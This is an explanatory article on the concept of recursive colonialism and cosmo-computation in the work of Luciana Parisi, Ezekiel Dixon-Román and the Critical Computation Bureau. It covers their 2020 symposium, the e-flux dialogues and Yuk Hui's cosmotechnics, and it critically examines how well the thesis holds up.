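# Recursive colonialism and cosmo-computation in the work of Luciana Parisi and the Critical Computation Bureau

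## The Critical Computation Bureau and its 2020 symposium

Recursive colonialism is a concept in the philosophy of technology. Luciana Parisi, a philosopher at Duke University, and Ezekiel Dixon-Román, who studies how institutions use numbers to sort people, set it out in *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation* (2020). They argue that colonial ways of knowing survive by adapting to whatever disturbs them, and that artificial intelligence is the form they take today. The essay also proposes cosmo-computation, which adapts the philosopher Yuk Hui's idea that there are many technologies, each with its own picture of the cosmos. Parisi and Dixon-Román belong to the Critical Computation Bureau, a collective that took up both ideas. Its members write critical theory but borrow heavily from computer science, and much of the argument depends on whether the borrowed terms keep their technical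 meanings.

Parisi is a former member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, according to her biographical note in e-flux Journal's *Dialogues on Recursive Colonialisms, Speculative Computation, and the Techno-social* (2021), the Bureau's main joint publication. The Unit was a group of theorists at the University of Warwick in the 1990s who mixed cybernetics, the science of control and feedback, with science fiction and electronic music. Parisi's first book, *Abstract Sex* (2004), is a philosophy of biotechnology and desire. *Contagious Architecture* (2013) is about algorithms in architectural and interaction design. She taught cultural studies at Goldsmiths, University of London, and directed a doctoral programme there, according to *Luciana Parisi* on Monoskop, a wiki on the arts and media. By 2020 she had moved to Duke.

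By 2014 she was also writing about indeterminacy in computation, and soon after about the incomputable, which is whatever no algorithm can produce. Her 2020 essay with Dixon-Román connects this interest in the limits of computation, by then at least six years old, to colonialism, a new subject for her.

Dixon-Román, who taught at the University of Pennsylvania's School of Social Policy and Practice at the time of the symposium, came from the study of measurement. *Inheriting Possibility* (2017), Dixon-Román's book, examines quantification in education and how societies pass advantage from one generation to the next. Dixon-Román treats the practices of quantification as active parts of a political system, with race among their byproducts. In this view, a test score or a risk score helps create the categories it appears only to record.

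The Bureau's other three members are Tiziana Terranova, Oana Pârvan and Brian D'Aquino. Terranova, a professor of cultural studies and digital media at the University of Naples L'Orientale, had written with Parisi on genetic engineering and artificial life as early as 2000. The group works from the United States, Britain and southern Italy. In its announcement of the journal issue, e-flux (2021) says the collective aims to "intervene in the techno-politics of racial capitalism and its recursive regeneration".

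### Recursion and racial capitalism

"Recursion" has two ordinary technical meanings, and Parisi and Dixon-Román use both.

The first is feedback, and the usual example is a thermostat. It measures a room's temperature, compares it with the chosen temperature, and turns the heating on or off. The heating changes the temperature, which the thermostat then measures again, so the result of one round is the starting point of the next. If someone opens a window, the thermostat detects the drop in temperature and keeps the heating on for longer, without needing any instructions about windows.

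The second meaning comes from programming and mathematics, where a recursive procedure is one that calls itself. Take the factorial of a whole number n, written n!, which for any n above zero is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. Two rules are enough to define it:

0! = 1
n! = n × (n − 1)! for every n above 0

To find 4!, the procedure calls itself to find 3!, and so on down to 0!, where the first rule stops the recursion. The calls then return 1, 1, 2, 6 and 24 in turn. The calculation takes in nothing from outside and gives 24 every time. A thermostat, by contrast, is useful only in a room that loses heat.

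In its editorial to the journal issue, the Bureau defines recursion in terms of the self-regulation, self-adaptation and self-regeneration of systems. This is clearly a strong version of the feedback meaning. It resembles a thermostat that learns a household's habits and rewrites its own schedule to account for past disturbances, rather than an ordinary thermostat, which never changes its own target. This is roughly what the Bureau means when it applies the word to colonial knowledge. The factorial function does not modify itself in this way, so an argument that holds for one meaning of recursion need not hold for the other.

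The Bureau takes the term "racial capitalism" from Cedric Robinson, the political theorist who wrote *Black Marxism* (1983). It defines the term as singling out particular groups by race and drawing social and economic value from them. Plantation slavery is the clearest example. In their 2020 essay, Parisi and Dixon-Román treat this as part of how capitalism works, not as discrimination that a fairer market might remove from an economy otherwise indifferent to race. They read Robinson through Lisa Lowe, a scholar of literature and empire. Lowe argues that capitalism expands by using colonial divisions rather than by making labour and markets the same everywhere. It marks out some regions for production and others for neglect, and some populations for exploitation and others for disposal. If Lowe is right, the economy has to keep renewing racial divisions to grow, and the Bureau calls this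 renewal recursive.

### The symposium

The organisers had planned to hold the symposium in Naples but moved it online because of the pandemic and closed borders, according to EastEast's *Symposium on Recursive Colonialism to be Held Online*. It ran from 1 to 12 December 2020 under the title "Recursive Colonialism, Artificial Intelligence, and Speculative Computation". The Bureau uses "speculative computation" to mean rethinking the limits of knowledge from the standpoint of what cannot be measured.

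The Critical Computation Bureau's invitation, *Recursive Colonialism, Artificial Intelligence, and Speculative Computation* (2020), lists Duke's Trinity College of Arts and Sciences as the event's funder, in partnership with Social Policy and Practice at Pennsylvania and the humanities and social sciences department of L'Orientale. These are the universities of Parisi, Dixon-Román and Terranova respectively. Attendance was free. The organisers held dialogues and panel discussions on Zoom, broadcast musical sets on a YouTube channel, and shared links to film screenings on their website and social media. More than twenty speakers took part over the two weeks, and the programme included a selection of artworks by contributors from Europe, North America, Asia and Africa.

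The symposium included music and films because the Bureau wanted to mix "critical and creative practices". Steve Goodman, for instance, is both a theorist of sound and the electronic musician Kode9. The invitation lists computer science, information theory, black studies, political theory and media aesthetics among the fields whose methods the symposium would borrow. However, the speakers it names come from social theory, the humanities and the arts, with no computer scientist to respond to the Bureau's use of computer science. They include the philosopher Denise Ferreira da Silva, the theorist Jasbir Puar, the media scholar Ravi Sundaram and the artists Larry Achiampong and David Blandy.

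### The dialogues in e-flux journal

In December 2021 the Bureau guest-edited issue 123 of e-flux journal, an art publication that carries a lot of theory, and filled it with expanded versions of the symposium's conversations. The issue contains seven dialogues between scholars and one conversation with a language model. Each of the seven dialogues includes a member of the Bureau, and D'Aquino is the only member who doesn't take part in any of them. In most, each partner writes a short essay and replies to the other's. The guests were already sympathetic to the Bureau, so the objections they do raise are worth noticing.

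In their dialogue, Parisi and da Silva ask whether critics can turn technology against its colonial uses without keeping the old relation of master and tool. Parisi's other dialogue, with Goodman, is about artificial beings that escape their makers. Parisi reads Octavia Butler's novel *Mind of My Mind* and Jordan Peele's film *Get Out* as stories about the ownership of other people's minds and bodies. Goodman compares two versions of the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend. One is a military supercomputer, in a story by Stanisław Lem, that loses interest in war and then in humanity. The other is the machine rhythms of Black electronic music, as the critic Kodwo Eshun describes them. These interpretations of fiction and music are not evidence about how existing AI systems behave.

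Dixon-Román and Ramon Amaro, a scholar of art and visual culture, start with a 2020 *New York Times* feature that let readers adjust the age, gender and race of computer-generated faces. The faces came from a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images while a second tries to distinguish them from real ones. Dixon-Román interprets the blurred patches and mismatched accessories as traces of what the model could not compress, a "haunting" by the colonial history of racial classification. Engineers would attribute the same flaws to thin training data or the limits of the method, and the pictures alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Amaro, drawing on the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon, doubts that anyone can simply remove bias from technology, and calls for an altogether different relation between people and machines.

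Terranova's two dialogues are more historical. She and Iain Chambers, a scholar of the Mediterranean, discuss the sea as a "colonial lake" ruled until quite recently from London, Paris and Rome. They also discuss the habit of treating its southern shores as places with no technology of their own. She and Sundaram discuss the "techno-social", Terranova's term for a condition in which digital networks both carry social life and process it as data.

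Sundaram's contribution gives probably the most concrete case in the issue. In 1858 William Herschel, a British official in Bengal, asked a local contractor, Rajyadhar Konai, to press his inked hand onto a contract that already bore a signature. Years later Herschel sent copies of the prints to the eugenicist Francis Galton in London. Galton saw fingerprints as marks of identity and racial difference but never found a mathematical way to classify them. Edward Henry, Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose worked one out in Bengal. The system then spread to South Africa and later to Europe, and Sundaram sees colonial biometrics returning again in the security measures that followed the September 11 attacks.

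The Bureau's interest in this story is understandable, because in it a technique for governing colonial subjects becomes an input for governing everyone else. But a historian could equally describe it as a useful method spreading from one police force to the next. Calling it recursion in the strong sense would require showing that each round changed the system that produced the next one.

Chambers raises a similar worry directly with Terranova. He finds the term "perhaps too inclusive" and asks whether a cybernetic system can represent the violence of racial capitalism. He says that loops break down and some drift into extinction. The objection is friendly, but it challenges the core of the project, because a concept that fits every case of colonial persistence doesn't help us say when persistence should fail.

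Puar raises a different objection in her dialogue with Dixon-Román, warning against giving algorithms too much credit. She points to the 250,000 Punjabi farmers whose strike had lasted more than a year, which is an example of resistance by quite old methods. The dialogue is about government by algorithm and about populations that states keep in a condition of injury or delay. Puar's example is the West Bank, where checkpoints and detours lengthen journeys. Dixon-Román cites an experiment by Ali and colleagues on Facebook's advertising system, which predicts who will find an advertisement relevant before any user has reacted to it. The system delivered a bodybuilding advertisement to an audience more than 75 per cent male and a cosmetics advertisement to one more than 90 per cent female. These figures show software sorting people by prediction, but they concern gender and provide little evidence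 for the colonial origin that Dixon-Román attributes to the sorting.

In the last of the seven, Martina Tazzioli, who works on migration, describes how humanitarian agencies press asylum seekers to fill in questionnaires and give feedback on their own treatment. She calls this "participatory confinement", in which refugees help to improve the system that holds them and get nothing back. This is closer to literal feedback than most of the issue, since the refugees' answers are used to run the system. Pârvan replies with a question about redistribution, asking what states could do with the data they collected during the pandemic, or with the 427 billion dollars that she says companies and individuals kept from tax authorities in 2020.

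In their conversation with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, Ethan Plaue and William Morgan asked about secrets. The model generated the claim that its secrets were those of the universe. Plaue and Morgan conclude, more modestly, that somebody still has to interpret what the model produces.

### The texts from 2020 to 2025

The idea predates the symposium. Duke University's *Luciana Parisi* lists two earlier pieces from 2020 on data capitalism, one of them a chapter with Dixon-Román whose title already includes the phrases "sociogenic prediction" and "recursive indeterminacies". "Sociogenic" refers to the way social codes such as race become part of bodies and experience, an idea from Fanon that the theorist Sylvia Wynter developed. *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation* came out in the online edition of the journal *Social Text* in November 2020, a few weeks before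 the symposium opened, and the e-flux issue followed a year later.

Parisi then took up the philosophical side alone. In *Recursive philosophy and negative machines*, Parisi (2022) asks what philosophy has become now that computers make predictions and decisions that once seemed to need conceptual thought. "Cosmocomputation and Negpoethics", published in January 2025, again in *Social Text*, reused the word "cosmo-computation" from the 2020 title without its hyphen.

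In September of that year, four of the Bureau's five members published a short article. *Recursive apocalypse* (Dixon-Román, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) treats fascism as part of the same continuing logic and connects it to the spread of AI systems across the planet. Although the pandemic prompted only the 2020 essay, the four members still base their argument on the mechanism that Parisi and Dixon-Román described in 2020, and still look to cosmocomputation for a form of resistance.

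## How colonial knowledge is said to renew itself through feedback

In *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation*, Parisi and Dixon-Román move quickly between the pandemic, novels, cybernetics and policing, and they never set out their argument in order. Put in order, it has four steps:

1. A system of knowledge centred on Man, the Western picture of the human that passes for the human as such, meets something it cannot explain.
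2. The people who depend on that system treat the unexplained thing as a threat to the whole world. Parisi and Dixon-Román call this apocalypse.
3. They absorb the threat by adjusting the system's categories.
4. Racial division returns in a new form.

The adjusted categories then meet the next disturbance, which is what makes the process a loop.

Most of the history behind these steps comes from Wynter's *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003). In Wynter's account, medieval Europe defined people by their faith, and its outsiders were heretics, infidels and idolaters. Renaissance humanists redefined the human being as a rational subject of the state. Europeans then treated the indigenous peoples of the Americas and enslaved Africans as the irrational opposite, so these groups came to "reoccupy the matrix slot of Otherness" that religious enemies had filled. In the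 nineteenth century, biology supplied another definition, and Europeans ranked people of African descent lowest on grounds of heredity. The reason for exclusion changed twice, but each definition still placed some group at the bottom. This history is probably the best support the thesis has, because Wynter names both the categories that changed and the people who were put in them.

The idea of feedback here comes from Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who brought cybernetics into the study of culture. Bateson held that a self-correcting system changes some things to keep a "descriptive statement" about itself true. For a thermostat, the statement might be that the room is at 20 degrees. Wynter uses the phrase for a society's account of what a human being is. Parisi and Dixon-Román borrow Bateson's idea of a "recursive epistemology", in which people rework the past into the present through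 shared myths.

Fanon helps explain why the result feels natural. In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), he describes a white child on a train pointing at him in fright, after which he can experience his own body only as the child sees it. Wynter develops this into the sociogenic principle, drawing on neurobiology to argue that racial codes work through brain chemistry. Parisi and Dixon-Román extend the principle more loosely to data and algorithms, which have no brain chemistry. It still applies in that people build social codes into labels and variables, and others later read the output as fact.

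Lowe supplies the economic motive. Somebody profits each time a colonial division returns, so a category that stops working is worth replacing.

### Apocalypse in 2020

The essay uses "apocalypse" in two senses: the end of the world as Man fears it, and the end of a world that colonised and enslaved people have already lived through. Parisi and Dixon-Román find the first in Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*, where the unknown takes the form of Blackness, and in *Apocalypse Now*, Francis Ford Coppola's film about Vietnam. The two senses are connected because those in power use violence to prevent the catastrophe they fear, and that violence inflicts a real catastrophe on other people.

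Dixon-Román (2026), in *Instrumentalizing Colonial Reason*, traces the fear of the unexplained to a division in European philosophy between an inner world of reason and an outer world for reason to act on. Enlightenment thinkers placed colonised people in the outer world. When something in that world behaves unexpectedly, it reminds reason's defenders that reason has limits, and they may experience this as the system breaking down.

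In 2020 the disturbance was a virus, and Parisi and Dixon-Román describe the response to it as "automated incarceration", meaning total dependence on digital systems. They don't equate staying at home with prison, which has a long history of racial violence. In their account, policing spread through everyday software and anti-Black violence intensified, while the official response protected the accumulation of capital. The Black Lives Matter protests then demanded the abolition of violent institutions, not just a fairer place within them.

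These events can be fitted to the four steps, but the essay gives no figures and doesn't trace how any particular category changed during the year. Lockdowns also had an ordinary medical purpose. And a pandemic can hurt some groups more than others without any adaptive system at work, because people who start with crowded housing and riskier jobs will fare worse even if nobody's ideas about race change.

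### Bias and prediction

Dixon-Román and Parisi (2020), in *Data capitalism and the counter futures of ethics in artificial intelligence*, think the usual ethical response to biased algorithms misses the colonial theory of knowledge behind the machine. Critics usually blame prejudiced or unrepresentative training data and call for better data and more openness. But a lender, for example, could publish its whole scoring formula and train it on a perfectly balanced sample, and applicants would still have no say in whether they should be ranked by a number. Dixon-Román and Parisi make the same objection to appeals to moral norms and to refusing the technology altogether.

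They also argue that companies profit from what data can become, an idea they develop from the critic Mark Fisher's notion of "science fiction capital". A firm that predicts who will miss a payment can charge that person more today. The article discusses three paradigms of prediction, then looks for possibilities of change in the indeterminacy of self-regulating systems. If firms profit from forecasts, correcting past records does not remove their incentive to sort people, but it may change how they sort them, because they build their forecasts from those records.

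Dixon-Román and Parisi attribute bias to colonial capital rather than to the technical machine as such. In their account, colonial capital keeps reclaiming technical possibilities that might have developed differently. This implies that the same machines could serve other ways of knowing.

In *Noisy Compression and Colonial Violence*, Parisi (2026) later gives an example of a correction going wrong. She recounts that Google's chatbot Gemini refused to draw a German soldier from 1943, but produced several people of colour in German uniforms when the prompt misspelled "soldier". Parisi concludes that a system designed to remove bias had learned to treat whiteness as the default that needs no label. In terms of the four steps, complaints about bias were the disturbance and the attempted correction was the adjustment. It is less clear that racial division returned, because a rule to vary skin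 colour without regard for history would produce the same pictures.

Predictive policing is a clearer example. Parisi and Dixon-Román discuss it in their 2020 book chapter, according to Scannell (2026), in *Machining Coloniality and Learning Otherwise*. The simplified version below and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and each police patrol records one offence. Because of a legacy of segregation, the first district gets 60 patrols and the second gets 40, so police record 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. Software that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send 60 and 40 again, although both districts have the same number of offences. If it instead moves ten patrols a month to the district with the higher count, the split becomes 70 to 30 and then 80 to 20.

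So far this is ordinary feedback, and a statistician could try to correct it by estimating unrecorded crime. Recursive colonialism requires the categories to change as well. Residents of the first district might start protesting, which the software did not predict. Officials might then call the protests a breakdown of order, scrap the map, and buy a system that scores individuals by their associates and past police stops, with no mention of race. Most of the people with high scores would live in the first district.

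In Scannell's account, Parisi and Dixon-Román concentrate on what such software learns. They distinguish "data modeling", which uses statistics to make sense of existing records, from "computational modeling", which aims at accurate prediction even if nobody can interpret the model. Accuracy is judged against "crime" as police forces define it, though the same methods could be used to look for "threats to democracy". Scannell adds that developers have borrowed models of earthquake aftershocks and predators' hunting patterns, using natural processes to support a social hierarchy.

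Scannell also writes that nobody can tell whether the software works, because successful prevention leaves no crime to record. That goes too far, since a city could introduce the software in some districts, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest.

### Fascism, borders and electronic waste

In *Recursive apocalypse*, Dixon-Roman and colleagues describe planetary computing as a reconfigured version of colonial expropriation in the Americas, Africa, Asia and Europe. Including Europe matters to their claim about fascism, because violence within the continent can then be part of the same colonial pattern. Aimé Césaire, the Martinican poet and politician, had similarly argued in *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950) that Nazism applied to Europeans the methods they had used on colonised peoples. But historians also explain fascism by military defeat, economic collapse and fear of communism,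 so a recursive account would have to show what the colonial loop adds to these explanations.

Parisi and Dixon-Román have also revised their account of what disturbs the system. The 2020 essay uses "contingency" for many things, including machine errors and accidents. In *Cosmocomputation and Negpoethics*, Dixon-Román and Parisi (2025) treat contingency as a mark of continuous rebellion, which recursion has to tame through war on dispossessed populations. This change is useful because an uprising, unlike a virus, has aims, and people can learn from how the authorities responded to earlier uprisings.

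*Technology, Postcoloniality, and the Mediterranean* (Terranova and Chambers, 2021) applies the thesis to borders. Terranova describes the sea as a laboratory for technologies that control movement and secure borders, and Chambers points to the growing use of drones to watch migrants. Borders could well be a case of literal feedback if migrants change their routes when patrols close one and the authorities then redesign their surveillance around the new route, but neither author documents such a sequence.

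In *Cyborgs and Core Dump*, Orsenigo (2025) applies the idea to *Core Dump* (2018–2019), a series of four films by the South African artist François Knoetze. The films are set in Kinshasa, Shenzhen, New York and Dakar, along the route that electronics take from mine to rubbish dump. In the New York film, subway doors cut a military robot in half. One half takes the body of a white male mannequin and visits Wall Street and the Apple Store. The other takes the body of a damaged Black female mannequin, ends up among electronic waste, and travels by container to a dump in Dakar. In the Dakar film, a computer explodes in a repairman's face, and he has to build its parts into his body to survive.

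Orsenigo sees the "user", the rightful master of a machine, as the form Man takes in relation to technology. The repairman breaks the loop by returning to an unfinished moment in African history and starting again from there. At one point he takes the place of Léopold Senghor, Senegal's first president, at a 1975 conference of non-aligned countries.

A core dump is a copy of a program's memory, saved when the program crashes. Orsenigo treats it as a point from which to restart, but programmers normally use one to find out what caused the crash. The programmers' use suits the films quite well, since they follow the damage back along a supply chain. The films are fiction and can't establish that colonialism is recursive. But the supply chain is real, and researchers could trace who is harmed by it.

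### Divide and conquer

Parisi and Dixon-Román describe recursion in computing as a programming technique of "divide-and-conquer". They say that this colonialist language and logic is "not random nor by happenstance". The textbook example is merge sort, which puts a list in order. Given [5, 2, 8, 1], it splits the list into [5, 2] and [8, 1], then splits those into single numbers, which need no sorting. It then merges the pieces in pairs, repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. This gives [2, 5] and [1, 8], and then [1, 2, 5, 8].

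The reason for doing this is speed. If T(n) is the work needed for a list of n items, then roughly:

T(n) = 2T(n/2) + n

The first term is the work of sorting two half-sized lists, and the second is the work of merging them. It takes about log₂ n rounds of halving to reach single items, so the total is about n log₂ n. For a million items that is around 20 million steps, whereas comparing every pair would take about 500 billion.

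The link between colonial rule and this technique is mostly a shared phrase. The essay gives no evidence that the people who devised the technique drew on colonial government, which it would need to show that colonial rule caused it. Both practices split a whole into parts and deal with the parts separately, but a colonial power that divides a population gains from keeping the groups apart and ranking them. Merge sort treats both halves alike and is useless until it has rejoined them. It is also the wrong kind of recursion for the thesis. Like the factorial function, it calls itself but takes in nothing new along the way, so it can't adapt to a disturbance as colonial knowledge supposedly does.

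A more defensible argument would be that both practices descend from the same habit of thought. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes advised dividing every difficulty into as many parts as possible, and historians could look for that habit in both programming manuals and colonial administration. This argument would be awkward for the essay, which also credits Bateson's idea of recursion with breaking away from Descartes. It would also fit badly with the data capitalism article's claim that bias doesn't come from the machine.

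### What would count against the thesis

Chambers has objected in print that the term "recursive" is too inclusive. Terranova's reply does not really answer this, because it defends mathematics against the charge of being purely rationalist. The other objections to the thesis here, including the criticism of the divide-and-conquer comparison, are analysis with no published source. The thesis seems to be confirmed whether racial hierarchy stays the same or changes, since the first would count as colonialism persisting and the second as colonialism adapting.

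One claim in *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation* could be contradicted by history. Parisi and Dixon-Román write that every apocalypse expands enslavement, and that each round brings "an even more intensified form" of it. The American Civil War is a hard case for this claim. It was a catastrophe for the slaveholding order and ended with legal freedom for about four million people. Convict leasing and segregation followed, as the thesis would lead us to expect, but it would be very hard to show that they were a more intense form of enslavement than slavery itself.

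Wynter's account is easier to test, because she predicts which groups will hold which positions in the social hierarchy. Citing the sociologists Herbert Gans and Andrew Hacker, she argues that Black Americans returned to the bottom after the 1960s, while newer nonwhite groups gained standing by keeping their distance from Black Americans. If Black Americans' wealth and imprisonment rates converged lastingly with those of everyone else, that would count against her account.

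Parisi and Dixon-Román's best reply to the charge that their thesis is untestable would start from Bateson. A thermostat changes the heating to keep the temperature the same, and claims about how it works can still be tested. In a passage of *Recursive apocalypse* quoted by Orsenigo, the Bureau's members write that recursion "is not about linear derivation". The practice of dividing and ranking people returns under "different forms of authority". On this reading, only changes that preserve the division support the thesis. The 2020 essay also calls the loop "breakable", on the grounds that the system cannot absorb what is foreign to it without changing.

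This is a good reply, but it needs a target specified in advance, which the essay lacks. We know a thermostat's target temperature before anyone opens a window. To test recursive colonialism in the same way, someone would first have to say what the system holds constant, such as the gap in land ownership between two groups. They would then have to find a shock that narrowed the gap, and identify who widened it again and how. They would probably also find cases where the gap stayed narrow, and those would be the best places to learn how the loop breaks.

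## From Yuk Hui's cosmotechnics to cosmo-computation

Parisi and Dixon-Román draw on Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, for a way out of the colonial loop. *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (Hui, 2017) presents the problem as an antinomy, Kant's term for two claims that contradict each other although each seems well supported. The thesis is that technology is a human universal, because people everywhere store memory outside their heads, for instance in writing, and make tools that take over work from their hands and teeth. The antithesis is that technology isn't universal, because each culture's picture of the cosmos makes some techniques possible and rules out others. In that case "there is no one single technology, but rather multiple cosmotechnics".

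As Pavanini explains in *Cosmotechnics from an anthropotechnological perspective*, Hui agrees that tools extend the body in the same way everywhere, but denies that they have the same meaning everywhere. The archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan had attributed differences between technical traditions to their natural surroundings, and Hui adds social, cultural and metaphysical causes. A canal moves water in any country, but people who think the river is a god will have their own rules about where to dig. Hui needs the stronger claim that cosmology affects what people build, because if it only affected what they thought about their tools, there would still be one technology with many interpretations.

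Hui defines cosmotechnics as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities", which include both craft and art. Pavanini's example is the ritual use of drugs. A community fixes the dose, the time and the setting, and the ceremony connects its members' duties to one another with the gods they believe govern nature. Pavanini adds that the moral and cosmic orders don't exist separately beforehand, and that people acquire both through practices like this one.

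Hui is arguing with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who contrasted Greek *technē*, a way of bringing things forth, with modern technology, which treats everything as stock to draw on. In Heidegger's view, a modern engineer sees a river as a supply of hydroelectric power. Hui shares much of Heidegger's worry about modern technology, but objects that he leaves room for only two kinds of technology, both European.

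### Qi and Dao

Hui's test case is China, where philosophers have long debated the relation between Qi and Dao. Qi here means a tool or vessel (器), not the better-known qi of breath and energy (氣). Dao is the way, the order that things follow. An ancient commentary on the *Book of Changes* places Dao "above forms" and Qi "below forms", meaning that Qi, unlike Dao, takes up space.

The story of the butcher Pao Ding in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, shows how the two can come together. A bad butcher hacks through bone and needs a new knife every month, while a good one cuts through tendons and needs one every year. Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years because he slides it through the gaps between the joints. As a beginner he saw a whole bullock, after three years he saw its parts, and now he hardly uses his eyes. He tells the duke that he loves the Dao more than skill, and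 the duke replies that Pao Ding has taught him how to live. Hui concludes that nobody can perfect a technique just by improving the tool.

Butchery also appears in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates says that a good thinker, unlike a clumsy butcher, divides things at their natural joints. The physical skill is much the same in both books, but Plato uses it to explain how to define concepts, while the *Zhuangzi* uses it to explain how to live. The comparison fits Hui's view that tools can work alike everywhere and still mean different things. It gives less support to the claim that cosmology affects what people build, since both butchers would want about the same knife.

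Hui warns that the story is only one example from antiquity. Chinese thinkers revised their account of Qi and Dao in response to several crises, including the decline of the Zhou dynasty and the spread of Buddhism. They took up the question again after the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, but understood little about modern technology and were too eager to find Chinese equivalents for Western ideas. Confucian and Daoist writers had looked to nature for meaning, but attitudes had changed greatly by 1923, when the intellectual Hu Shi wrote the words of a song for the Science Society of China. Hui quotes it in *On the Persistence of the Non-modern*. The singers declare that they don't worship nature, and promise to beat him, boil him and make him push wagons and deliver letters.

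Hui wants cultures to take over modern technology within their own frameworks, not to undo this history. He thinks this would produce technodiversity. In *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century* (2019), an interview with the media theorist Geert Lovink, he asks whether American pressure would lead Huawei to develop its own operating system or just "another version of Android coded in Chinese". Huawei has since built its own system, HarmonyOS, and removed Android's code from later versions. But people use it for the same kinds of apps, so building a separate operating system doesn't necessarily create technodiversity in Hui's sense.

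### Recursive machines and accidents

Parisi wrote an endorsement for Hui's *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), praising its resistance to "totalizing and deterministic systems". The book is the source of the second idea she and Dixon-Román took from Hui, an account of how recursive systems deal with contingency, meaning anything unforeseen.

Hui told Lovink that recursion resembles a spiral, because each loop differs from the one before. A clock runs through a fixed chain of causes, and one accident can stop it. A recursive system needs accidents, because it develops by absorbing them. Living things do this, and Hui thinks machine learning does too. A spam filter, for example, can improve when someone reports a scam it missed.

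Hui's contrast between old and new machines oversimplifies the history. He puts steam engines in the same class as clocks, but in 1788 James Watt added a feedback device, the governor, to his engines. When an engine ran too fast, the governor's two spinning weights swung outward and reduced the steam. Hui also mixes the two technical meanings of recursion, as Parisi and Dixon-Román do. He recalls admiring as a student how a few lines of recursive code could solve a complicated problem, but such code doesn't learn from accidents.

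In *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation*, Parisi and Dixon-Román base their claim that the colonial loop can be broken on Hui's reading of Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology. On this reading, the feedback that makes a system possible also prevents it from ever becoming complete.

Hui doesn't provide enough to support this conclusion. To break the loop, a disturbance would have to change what the system is for, and most don't. The spam filter changes with each new scam, but the change makes it better at the same job. Hui himself sees the danger, and tells Lovink that philosophy must oppose the totalising tendency of organic thinking, which he sees taking technical form in things like social credit systems.

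### From craft to computation

Parisi and Dixon-Román keep Hui's rejection of a single universal technology, and quote his antithesis with approval. They also share his dislike of a shallower diversity, in which other cultures gain access to technology only if they accept the idea of progress that comes with it. An example would be an app that is translated into forty languages but ranks posts the same way in all of them.

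Hui's definition of cosmotechnics mentions craft and art, and his main example is a man with a knife. Parisi and Dixon-Román require differences between cosmologies to appear in computation itself. They ask how algorithms, binary digits and probabilities could enter different cultures' accounts of reality. They use "cosmo-computation" to mean computing that many logics and cosmologies can transform, without one universal standard to mediate between them. They insist that computation must change "first in itself" before it can be open to non-Western cosmologies.

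Navigation shows how demanding Parisi and Dixon-Román's standard is. Navigators from the Caroline Islands in Micronesia traditionally picture the canoe as standing still while the islands move past it. A programmer could write a navigation app that shows the sea this way, but the app would rely on the same satellites, chips and arithmetic as any other, and its owner could still sell the user's location. By their standard, the app would only be a new display on the old technology. Parisi and Dixon-Román don't describe a working program that would meet it.

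Parisi's dialogue with Denise Ferreira da Silva, *Black Feminist Tools, Critique, and Techno-poethics* (Parisi and Ferreira da Silva, 2021), shows why she distrusts craft. She criticises Heidegger and later philosophers of media for trying to rescue technology through *poiesis*, the Greek word for making or bringing forth. She considers this a conservative return to an idealised past. Citing the scholar Louis Chude-Sokei, she recalls that nineteenth-century writers compared enslaved people to machines that could carry out tasks but never originate an idea. The picture of a creative maker with a mindless tool is therefore implicated in slavery, because slaveholders put human beings in the place of the tool.

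Parisi does not name Hui in this passage, and Hui does not want to return to the Greeks. But a reader who shares Parisi's concerns might notice that Pao Ding is a servant and that the duke is the one who learns how to live.

The Bureau's 2021 editorial in e-flux Journal moves further from Hui. He writes that "every non-European culture must systematize its own cosmotechnics", whereas the Bureau says cosmo-computation does not reclaim the history of technology from the local, the periphery or the colonies. It fears a "double pincer", in which universalism and multiculturalism both leave Western Man as the standard. It also admits that cosmo-computation still carries "the specter of whiteness" and the legacy of slavery, since no computational scheme can erase anti-Blackness. This admission is candid, but it means that readers cannot identify cosmo-computation by its freedom from the colonial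 past, and the Bureau gives no other test.

The definition has also shifted. In 2020, Parisi and Dixon-Román wrote that cosmo-computations refuse recursive logic. A year later, the Bureau wrote that cosmo-computation "entails a fully automated recursive system", supposedly with no human in the loop. Perhaps the Bureau meant computing as it is now, and Parisi and Dixon-Román meant what could come of it, but neither text explains the change.

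Terranova gives the most practical version. In her dialogue with Chambers, she takes up Salvatore Iaconesi's proposal for artificial intelligence that communities own in common and grow locally, instead of large server farms and proprietary algorithms. She also wants to draw on Mediterranean knowledge of farming, navigation, medicine and finance, and she makes free movement across the sea a condition of the project. Terranova denies that this is a return to premodern localism, but it comes quite close to recovering knowledge from the periphery, an approach that the Bureau's own editorial rejects in the same issue.

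### The dispute over colonialism

Hui says he wants to go beyond postcolonial criticism, which he faults for failing to address technology. He had already made the same point in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), although its introduction calls postcolonial theories an "arguable exception" to the lack of original thinking about technology in the East.

Hui argues the point most fully against Enrique Dussel, a Latin American philosopher who hoped for a "transmodern" dialogue in which cultures would learn from modernity and criticise it from their own standpoints. Hui asks how they could do so while one technological system is transforming all of them. He also cites the historian Arnold Toynbee, who argued that East Asian societies turned Europeans away in the sixteenth century because the Europeans brought their religion along with their technology. In the nineteenth century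 these societies accepted the technology alone, believing it to be neutral, and it changed them anyway.

This argument is serious because it explains why political independence often leaves so much in place. A new government can expel colonial officials but keep the power stations, engineering textbooks and attitude to nature they brought. Hu Shi's song is good evidence for this, because Chinese scientists sang about beating and boiling nature without a colonial government telling them to.

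The Bureau can reply that Hui starts his history too late. He says that technology allowed the West to defeat China and Japan, but colonialism had helped to produce that technology. Enslaved people grew much of the cotton for Britain's mills, for example, though historians disagree about how much slavery contributed to industrial growth overall. If modern technology developed partly through racial exploitation, a philosopher who treats that exploitation as a separate topic will misunderstand the technology as well as the politics.

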